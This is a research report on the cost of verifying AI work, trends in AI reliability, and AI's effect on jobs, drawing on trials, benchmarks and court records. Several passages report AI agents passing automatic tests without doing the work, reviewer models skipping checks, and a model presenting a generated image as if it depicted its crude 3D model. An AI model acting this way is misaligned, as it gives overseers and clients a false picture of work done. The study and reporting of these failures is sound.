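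Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that agents do not have to reach 99.9% performance, because they are already useful if an experienced lawyer supervises them. On this view, a memo that meets 51 of 55 criteria is a good draft, and the lawyer's job is to find the four it misses. For an agent such as Astra, those four failures are far more likely to be omissions or mistakes in analysis than invented facts about the case. Checking the memo's statements against the documents it cites would therefore miss most of the problems, so the lawyer would also have to know what a complete memo should contain.

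## Whether checking AI output costs less than doing the work

A lawyer could read the Crestview memo in ten minutes, but might have to open all eight contracts to be sure it doesn't misquote or omit a clause, and that is most of the original job. How long checking takes depends on which errors the reviewer is looking for and how sure the reviewer has to be.

### Why checking is hard

Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (The Conversation, 2026) that checking AI output is mentally demanding. People who write something themselves generally know when it is good enough. Reviewers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so it isn't obvious when they should stop. If they find an error, they have to correct it and then check the correction.

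Feigh also cites research on why people miss errors. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Text that is easy to read also seems more credible, so a model's fluency makes its output more convincing whether or not it is right. Airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. If office reviewers behave the same way, hallucinations will become harder to catch as they become rarer. Another study found that people were less likely to fix a mistake they had noticed if fixing it took more work.

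Much of this research is about memory, security screening and older kinds of automation. It explains why checking AI output may be slow or unreliable, but it doesn't measure how long checking takes.

### Review time and total time

On GDPval, the test of office tasks described earlier, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 public tasks and 109 minutes to review one, according to Lijo. Review therefore took 27% as long as the work, well below the 50% that Xu, Hou and colleagues assumed in their example of a firm that checks everything.

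The saving is still smaller than those figures suggest, because an expert who rejects a draft has spent the review time for nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it and does the task by hand if the draft is unsatisfactory. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its work to the human's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes

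$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With a model whose drafts were acceptable 80% of the time, the expert would be about 2.1 times as fast. Even if every draft were perfect, the figure could not exceed 3.6 while the expert kept reviewing them all. OpenAI's announcement that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts counted only the model's time.

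The 109 minutes is the time graders spent comparing pieces of work for a study. A professional who had to sign the result might take longer, and a manager who knew the project well might need much less.

### What controlled trials found

Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure all the time the work takes, including writing prompts, waiting, checking and correcting. The table shows results that Lijo collected from published trials.

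| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting, task that suited the model | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Consulting, task that the model did badly | 18–30% less | Wrong answers up by 14–25 percentage points |
| Physicians reasoning about cases | About 2 minutes more per case | Scores 6.5% higher |
| Experienced programmers, early 2025 | 19% more | No significant difference in later fixes |

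The two consulting results come from the same trial. The researchers chose one task because it looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled it badly. On that task, consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or checked little because a mistake in an experiment would harm nobody.

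The programming result comes from a METR trial, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Feigh attributes the slowdown to an added verification step. But the trial varied only whether developers could use AI, so the extra time may also have gone on prompting and waiting.

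Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the developers' total hours rose by 24%, because some tasks done with AI took a very long time. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The remaining tasks were probably those on which AI helped least. On these, ten developers from the first trial were 18%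 faster with AI and the 47 new ones were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of 9% (METR, 2026). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, compared two models rather than work with and without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. So the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools. However, anyone can check whether a program runs faster by timing it, and few legal or consulting tasks have such a simple test.

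In other fields, too, correcting an AI's work can be quicker than starting from nothing. In a 2026 study, *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, 13 research coordinators extracted data from clinical trial protocols. Each started one protocol with an empty spreadsheet and another with a spreadsheet an AI had filled in. With the AI's spreadsheet, the median time fell from 150 minutes to 90, and the mean fell by 47 minutes, or about 28%.

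In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), by contrast, three physicians rated AI drafts of 24 patient reports about as good as their own but noticed no significant saving in time, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. One likely reason for the difference is that the coordinators could check each spreadsheet cell against a particular passage in the protocol, while the physicians had to vouch for a judgement about a whole patient. However, the study included only three physicians and relied on their impressions of the time saved.

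### What workers report

Surveys reach many more people than trials, but they record what workers believe. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation* describes a survey by the software company Workday in which 85% of employees said AI saved them one to seven hours a week and that they lost 40% of that time to correcting, rewriting or fact-checking its output. Someone who saved five hours and lost 40% of them would still be three hours ahead, although headlines presented the result as bad news. Tech.co's *Study* adds that 77% of the most frequent users checked AI work at least as carefully as work by people.

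The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points, so the hours reported in such surveys may be badly wrong. Some of the reported savings may also come from not checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research said they would trust its summaries without further checks. Those who trusted it more tended to expect larger time savings, although none had completed a review with it.

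When the person using AI doesn't check its output, someone else often has to. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that studies of AI users miss this work because it falls on judges, managers, clients and colleagues. In a survey of 1,150 office workers reported by Futurism, 40% had received AI-generated work that looked good but had little substance, and dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. Colleagues at the same level seem to be the largest source of such work. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, 40% of it passed between peers and 18% went from staff to their managers. A trial that stops timing when the first person hands over the work would count all of this time as saved.

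### Invented cases in court

Court decisions provide the best public record of failed checking. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

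*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, a decline he attributes largely to better models and tools. But he finds some cases late, so the totals for recent quarters will probably rise. If his quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now holds 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 of which were added after 2025 ended.

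These counts cannot be converted into an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates about one documented incident for every 41,000 American court cases since 2023. But many of those cases involved no AI, and the database contains only hallucinations that someone caught. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many.

Most of these errors were easy to find, since anyone can look up a citation for free in a minute or two, but the people responsible did not look. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had policies on checking AI output, yet it filed an emergency motion with more than 40 errors, which opposing counsel found, according to leehanchung's blog post *Don't Outsource Your Understanding* (2026). A lawyer in Alabama who had cited an invented precedent promised not to repeat his mistake, then cited more cases that did not exist "at the end of the very next sentence",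 according to a judge quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a barrister in London relied on a ruling that an AI had made up in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, and that this was one of at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

People who decide cases have made the same mistake. Charlotin records that a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

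Deloitte gave the Australian government a research report that contained material fabricated by AI, as longform.social describes, and later refunded part of its fee. Deloitte could easily have afforded to pay someone to look up the references.

These incidents show that a person's signature on a document is weak evidence that the person checked it. This matters for the argument that human review makes hallucination tolerable, because a reviewer who assumes there are no errors catches almost none. The incidents provide little evidence about whether checking costs as much as doing the work.

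### Legal research tools since the Stanford study

Invented cases should become rarer as lawyers move from general chatbots to tools that search real case law. In an early test of such tools, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their definition of a hallucination covers much more than invented cases.

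Those rates are out of date, but the problem remains. Of the 117 American cases in which Vaquill identified both a lawyer and a named AI tool, roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. In one, a lawyer before a federal appeals court admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. These cases don't show how often such tools hallucinate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used them without incident.

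Later evidence suggests that the typical error has changed. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. In Harvey's recent test of AI-written briefs, described by Hicks, even the strongest models, though they cited real cases, sometimes conceded points their client did not have to, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

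Some errors in AI-drafted legal documents take longer to check than others. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition passes a search of a citation database, and a lawyer skimming it may miss the error because the case often comes from a related area of law. A lawyer has to read the case to catch the error, and has to know the client's whole position to notice a missing argument.

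Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, concludes that AI's net value to lawyers will often be negligible, because their duty not to mislead the court means that any gain in efficiency brings a matching need to verify the output by hand. A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* replies that there is no paradox, because lawyers have always had to verify their work. A reader then defends Yuvaraj, arguing that his article is mainly about legal research, where checking is most burdensome.

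The critic is right about part of the work. A careful lawyer who writes a brief without AI also reads every case it cites, so using AI doesn't add that reading. The extra work is reading irrelevant cases the AI chose and searching for relevant ones it missed. If the AI chooses its cases well, the lawyer avoids most of the searching and drafting. If it chooses badly, the lawyer may have to redo the research, and Yuvaraj's conclusion holds.

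### Where checking is cheap

Checking takes the least effort when a program can do it or when the AI's answer points directly to the evidence. The table, which builds on a similar list by Hicks, applies this to errors in the Crestview memo and a court brief.

| Error | What catches it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or clause | A search of a case database or the contracts | Very low |
| Contract that the agent never opened | A comparison of its report with its log | Very low |
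| Case that a court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks later decisions | Low |
| Real case or clause misread | A reading of the passage | Moderate |
| Missing clause or weak argument | Someone who knows the documents and the client | High |

A firm could automate the first two checks completely. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers developers a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. It does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

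Programmers have the widest choice of quick checks, because they can run the code and test it. In one of the trials Lijo lists, programmers with an AI assistant finished a small, well-defined task in 56% less time. *The verification divide* reports that 4,867 developers in three company trials completed about 26% more tasks with AI, and argues that AI helps most on well-scoped work with fast feedback. But the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI, even though they could also run their code. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and the maintainer of a large project also has to read new code to see whether it fits.

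Formal mathematical proofs need even less human checking, since a reviewer only has to read the statement of the theorem, which may be far shorter than the proof. Much accounting and data work has similar partial checks. Totals have to match, balances have to reconcile, and an extracted figure has to appear in its source. Strategy, medical judgement and legal advice have few such checks, because a bad recommendation can be consistent with every available document.

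Automatic checks can also remove faults before a person sees the work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished files to images and inspect them, and the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The check worked best on stray black squares, which were obvious once the model looked at the page. They had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and they disappeared. The share of presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The rate at which graders preferred the model's work to the human's rose by only 5 percentage points.

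In Lijo's model of checking, making errors easier to find is more valuable than making them rarer. In the earlier example, an AI that erred one-fifth as often cut the review from about 12 minutes to 4 but still left 0.85% of drafts faulty. If links to the exact source passages instead let reviewers find errors five times faster, review would also take about 4 minutes, but only 0.17% of drafts would remain faulty. This prediction assumes that reviewers follow the links.

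### When a second model does the checking

A second AI model can read every source without getting bored, and its time costs little, but it can miss errors if it checks only some of the lines. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, described earlier, Lijo sometimes planted a wrong figure in a brief, and the reviewer model could look up the lines of company accounts behind the brief. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line.

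In the part of the experiment where Lijo understated the drafter's error rate for some reviewers, the reviewing model missed the wrong figure only when it did not open a line that exposed it. Even when Lijo also told the reviewers to treat the stated error rate as unverified, 26 of 40 called it unverified and then checked nothing. A firm would do better to require a look-up for every figure than to ask a model to be careful.

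Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the drafts contained no natural errors to compare them with. In another part of the experiment, a cheap model wrote the briefs and a stronger one reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write them alone. The final briefs had no errors either way, so the extra review had no benefit.

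Checking figures against accounts is also far easier than judging a whole piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. The grader is a cheap substitute for a human opinion of the work, but its approval does not prove that a document is correct.

How much protection a second opinion gives depends on how often both models make the same mistake. If the first model is wrong with probability $e$, and the second repeats or accepts a share $m$ of those errors, then

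$$\Pr(\text{undetected error}) = e \times m.$$

Suppose the first model gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the second model accepts a tenth of those errors, 1% of all answers are wrong and undetected, and if it accepts half, 5% are. Asking the same model twice gives some idea of how large this accepted share, $m$, can be. About a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on SimpleQA passed Kalai and colleagues' agreement check. A different model would probably share fewer of these errors, though models trained on much of the same text may share more than their makers expect.

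Two models are especially likely to give the same wrong answer when the documents are misleading. In the telecoms task from the consulting study, a second model that checked the call-length benchmark only against the slide would confirm the wrong figure, because the correction is in a footnote in another document. Running a calculation, opening the original source or rewording the question gives the second model a chance to find something the first one missed, but rereading the same draft often does not.

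Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026) gives an example of tools disagreeing. A law professor doubted Claude's claim about Supreme Court precedent. When he objected, Claude apologised but still failed to mention a contrary precedent. He then asked Gemini, ChatGPT and a Westlaw research tool, which all told him he was right and led him to the correct authority. This saved him the search, but he still had to read the cases and check whether later courts had overturned them before he could be sure. He had consulted the other tools only because he already knew enough law to doubt Claude's answer.

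## How fast reliability is improving

Reliability is improving fast enough for an employer if an AI will soon succeed at a given kind of task often enough for the employer to accept its work without review. In the earlier cost example, the required success rate was about 96% when an error cost the firm $2,000 and 99.92% when it cost $100,000. When an AI will reach the required rate depends on its current success rate and how quickly its failure rate is falling. Most published trends describe success rates far below either level.

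### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, the group that ran the programmer trials. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the model often finishes much sooner. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

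METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad h_s = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

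where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and $h_s$ is the horizon at success rate $s$.

In the table, GPT-5's horizons come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 2026 figures come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises.

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
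| Best public models, February–March 2026 | about 12 hours (5–61 hours) | about 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| Companies' internal models, same period | probably 16 hours or more | probably 3–4 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate. If it is 50%, the length of task that models finish 80% of the time is probably between 4 and 10 hours, because Metavert puts that length at a tenth to a quarter of the length they finish 50% of the time.

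METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If the 50% horizon is eight times as long as the 80% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach the 50% horizon's current length after three doublings, or about 11 months. So when a model completes a kind of task half the time, its successors should complete it 80% of the time within a year.

Both figures are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could recognise the tasks in the first group could have automated them in 2025.

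### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but the formula can produce one. Horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80% imply about 44 seconds at 99%. That estimate is very uncertain, because METR's range for the 80% horizon runs from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. If the 50% horizon is fixed at 12 hours, this roughly threefold range at 80% becomes a nearly fiftyfold range at 99%, from about 6 seconds to 5 minutes. The 99% horizon would be between two and four years behind the 50% horizon.

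The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. High-reliability horizons are short, so many of them fall in the range where human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

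Faulty tasks also matter more at high thresholds. If 2% of the tasks contain a mistake that makes them impossible, a perfect model scores 98% and has no 99% horizon, while its 50% horizon hardly changes. Scoring errors can also favour the model. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Typically, the agent had passed the automatic test without doing the work.

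The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time by no more than 10%. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon would shift a forecast by only about four months.

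### Freelance projects

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The Remote Labor Index, which Marcus cited as evidence that AI was not about to take people's jobs, uses projects much closer to what clients buy. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

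In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as Import AI (2026) reported. That result covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Those projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), so their absence probably did not distort the result much. Scale Labs has since listed the score as 15.8%.

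Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes July tests in which agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Employers can buy better software as well as better models, so the gain is real, but it doesn't measure how fast the models themselves improved. The older Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with similar software and the $50 budget.

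Although successes rose sixfold, the share of projects that failed fell only from 97.5% to about 84%, so roughly six of every seven earlier failures remained.

Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the earlier agents' failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. Neither is a hallucination in itself. But when GPT-5.5 redesigned a bathroom, it supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. A client would have taken the picture for a view of the model.

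Two of the project's findings are also reasons for caution about other trends. Success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concludes that a time horizon cannot summarise performance on the projects. An agent may take minutes to finish digital artwork that would take a person hours, and still be unable to transcribe a piece of music. The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, whose threshold they set using older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. If AI judges are too generous to newer models elsewhere, tests that rely on them will make progress look faster than it is.

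Fable 5 has had several successors since July. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the available marks on everyday tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two in its title, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

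### Unaided work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on jobs that OpenAI researchers gave them. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

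These figures are among the most relevant available because they measure how often agents complete real tasks without help. Fortune (2026) reported that, in September, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

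The success rate of agents working unaided on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but their failure rate fell more slowly, from 77% to 54%. At that pace, the failure rate halves about every 14 months.

A rough calculation suggests that high reliability improved even less. METR's kind of curve, fitted to the two bands of task length, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
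|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this reading, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks that they still usually fail, but hardly more reliable on short ones. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. However, the writer Ramez Naam gives figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that imply a similar 80% horizon at OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and he also finds that it grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

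### From 20% to 1%

Suppose an agent gets 20% of contract reviews wrong and its error rate halves every $T$ months. The time it needs to reach an error rate $e$ is

$$T\log_2\frac{20\%}{e}.$$

Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 1% takes $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, halvings. If each halving takes six months, the agent reaches 1% in about 26 months. Its success rate rises by 10 percentage points in the first six months, 5 in the next six, then 2.5 and 1.25. Progress seems to stall on a chart of success rates, even though the failure rate keeps halving every six months. The agent would take about four years in total to reach the 0.075% that the firm with $100,000 losses needs.

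Progress can also actually slow down, because some errors become rarer more slowly than others. Suppose that common mistakes, such as misreading a standard change-of-control clause, account for 15 of the 20 percentage points of error and halve every four months. Unusual problems, such as a scanned side letter that cancels the clause, account for the other 5 and halve only every 18 months.

| Months from now | All errors halve every 6 months | Common errors halve every 4 months, unusual ones every 18 |
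|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | 5% | 5% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 36 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 42 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

After a year, the two agents have the same record, and a firm extrapolating from it would expect both to reach a 1% error rate after 26 months. The second agent takes 42 months, because by then nearly all its remaining errors are stubborn ones.

There are good reasons to expect results like those in the second column. Developers naturally work on common failures first, and have plenty of examples to learn from. A hundred reviews turn up about twenty failures to study when the error rate is 20%, but only about one when it is 1%. Better models may also not fix some failures. If 2% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to get right, the error rate will never reach 1% unless the agent asks for clarification or the client writes better instructions.

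### Whether to extrapolate

People who predicted slower progress than the trend have done badly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The figure reported in November, a working week, is at the top of the range she gave in January.

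There is also little sign that the underlying models are close to a limit on improvement. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models could predict text from the company's own code after their initial training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better prediction probably helps make models' work more dependable, but it doesn't guarantee it.

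Reliability may improve more slowly on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tests included such tasks. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Developers can train a model to code by running the code it writes and rewarding what works, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved less than accuracy, which also suggests slow progress.

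Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong about real work. He estimates that the 80% horizon implied by METR's benchmark is 33 times as long as the same models' horizon on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as their horizon at Google. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks. Naam's comparison also has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He estimates horizons from a general index of capability, and some of the tasks that researchers gave their agents may have been impossible.

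A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the benchmark's present level in 18 months. If it grew as slowly as the rough fit to OpenAI's figures suggests, that would take nearly eight years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether reliability on messy work follows the benchmark trend with a delay or follows a slower trend, and seven months of data from one company is too little to tell.

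The evidence for extrapolating is strongest for tasks where a program can check the result and a success rate of 80% or 90% is enough. Nobody has measured a trend for unsupervised work that needs 99% or more, so the evidence is weakest there. An employer would also learn late that an agent had become reliable enough, because confirming an error rate below 0.075% takes about 4,000 error-free reviews. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a firm that switched to each new model would have to restart the count before most of those reviews were done.

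## Whether AI is replacing workers while it still hallucinates

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that employers cannot automate any knowledge work until models stop hallucinating. It would be a system that still hallucinates, acts without a person's approval, and stays in use after its mistakes are known. If the employer also needs fewer people for the same work, AI has replaced workers. Such a case in customer service would be weak evidence about work like the Crestview memo, where errors have serious consequences.

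Machine translation may have automated some work years ago despite its errors. Fortune (2026) describes research that found an early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. A mistranslated listing might lose a sale or lead to a return, but that is a small loss compared with the benefit of reaching buyers in another country. Few sellers would have paid a translator for a single listing, so the feature probably didn't put many translators out of work.

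### Call centres

On cost alone, call centres should be easy to automate. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a forum post, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI. Suppose a call costs $5 with a person and 10 cents with an AI, and a wrong answer costs the firm $50. By the break-even formula, the AI saves the firm money unless it gets nearly 10 more calls wrong per 100 than the person does. If a wrong answer drives away a customer worth $500, the break-even point falls to about one more wrong call per 100.

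Call centre employment is falling. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest.

The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries as AI chatbots spread, but the timing alone proves little. A comparison within middle-income countries is more persuasive. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there followed the same trend as other office and administrative work. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring would not produce that pattern, but a change specific to call centres could, such as customers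 moving from the phone to self-service websites.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, it may not have automated anything. A 2025 study found that support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues stayed the same, a company could handle them with 13% fewer workers, and those workers would still answer every customer themselves. That reduction is more than twice the decline Revelio Labs measured. The headcount figures therefore support the view that AI can replace workers while it hallucinates, but they can't show how often it does so without human supervision.

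The Philippines appears to be an exception to the global trend. Its contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reports that the industry's association credits AI with helping the sector. But the association has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits, and its total also includes back-office work that involves no calls.

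Both trends could be real. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. AI could then displace workers in rich countries partly by moving their jobs to Manila. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that growth doesn't rule out displacement, because companies can cut some posts while they expand others, and might have hired more people without AI. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to take over tasks in both countries.

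### Employers who changed their minds

Several companies replaced customer service staff with AI and then went back to using people. If they did so because the AI gave false answers, these cases would be some of the best evidence that hallucination limits automation.

Marcus uses the example of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In early 2024 it announced that AI was doing the work of 700 people in customer service, and it froze hiring. By the spring of 2025 it was recruiting again, having decided that at least some customers needed a real person. *Fortune* corrected Marcus's article, which originally said that Klarna had laid workers off. The company had only stopped hiring, so its workforce shrank as people left.

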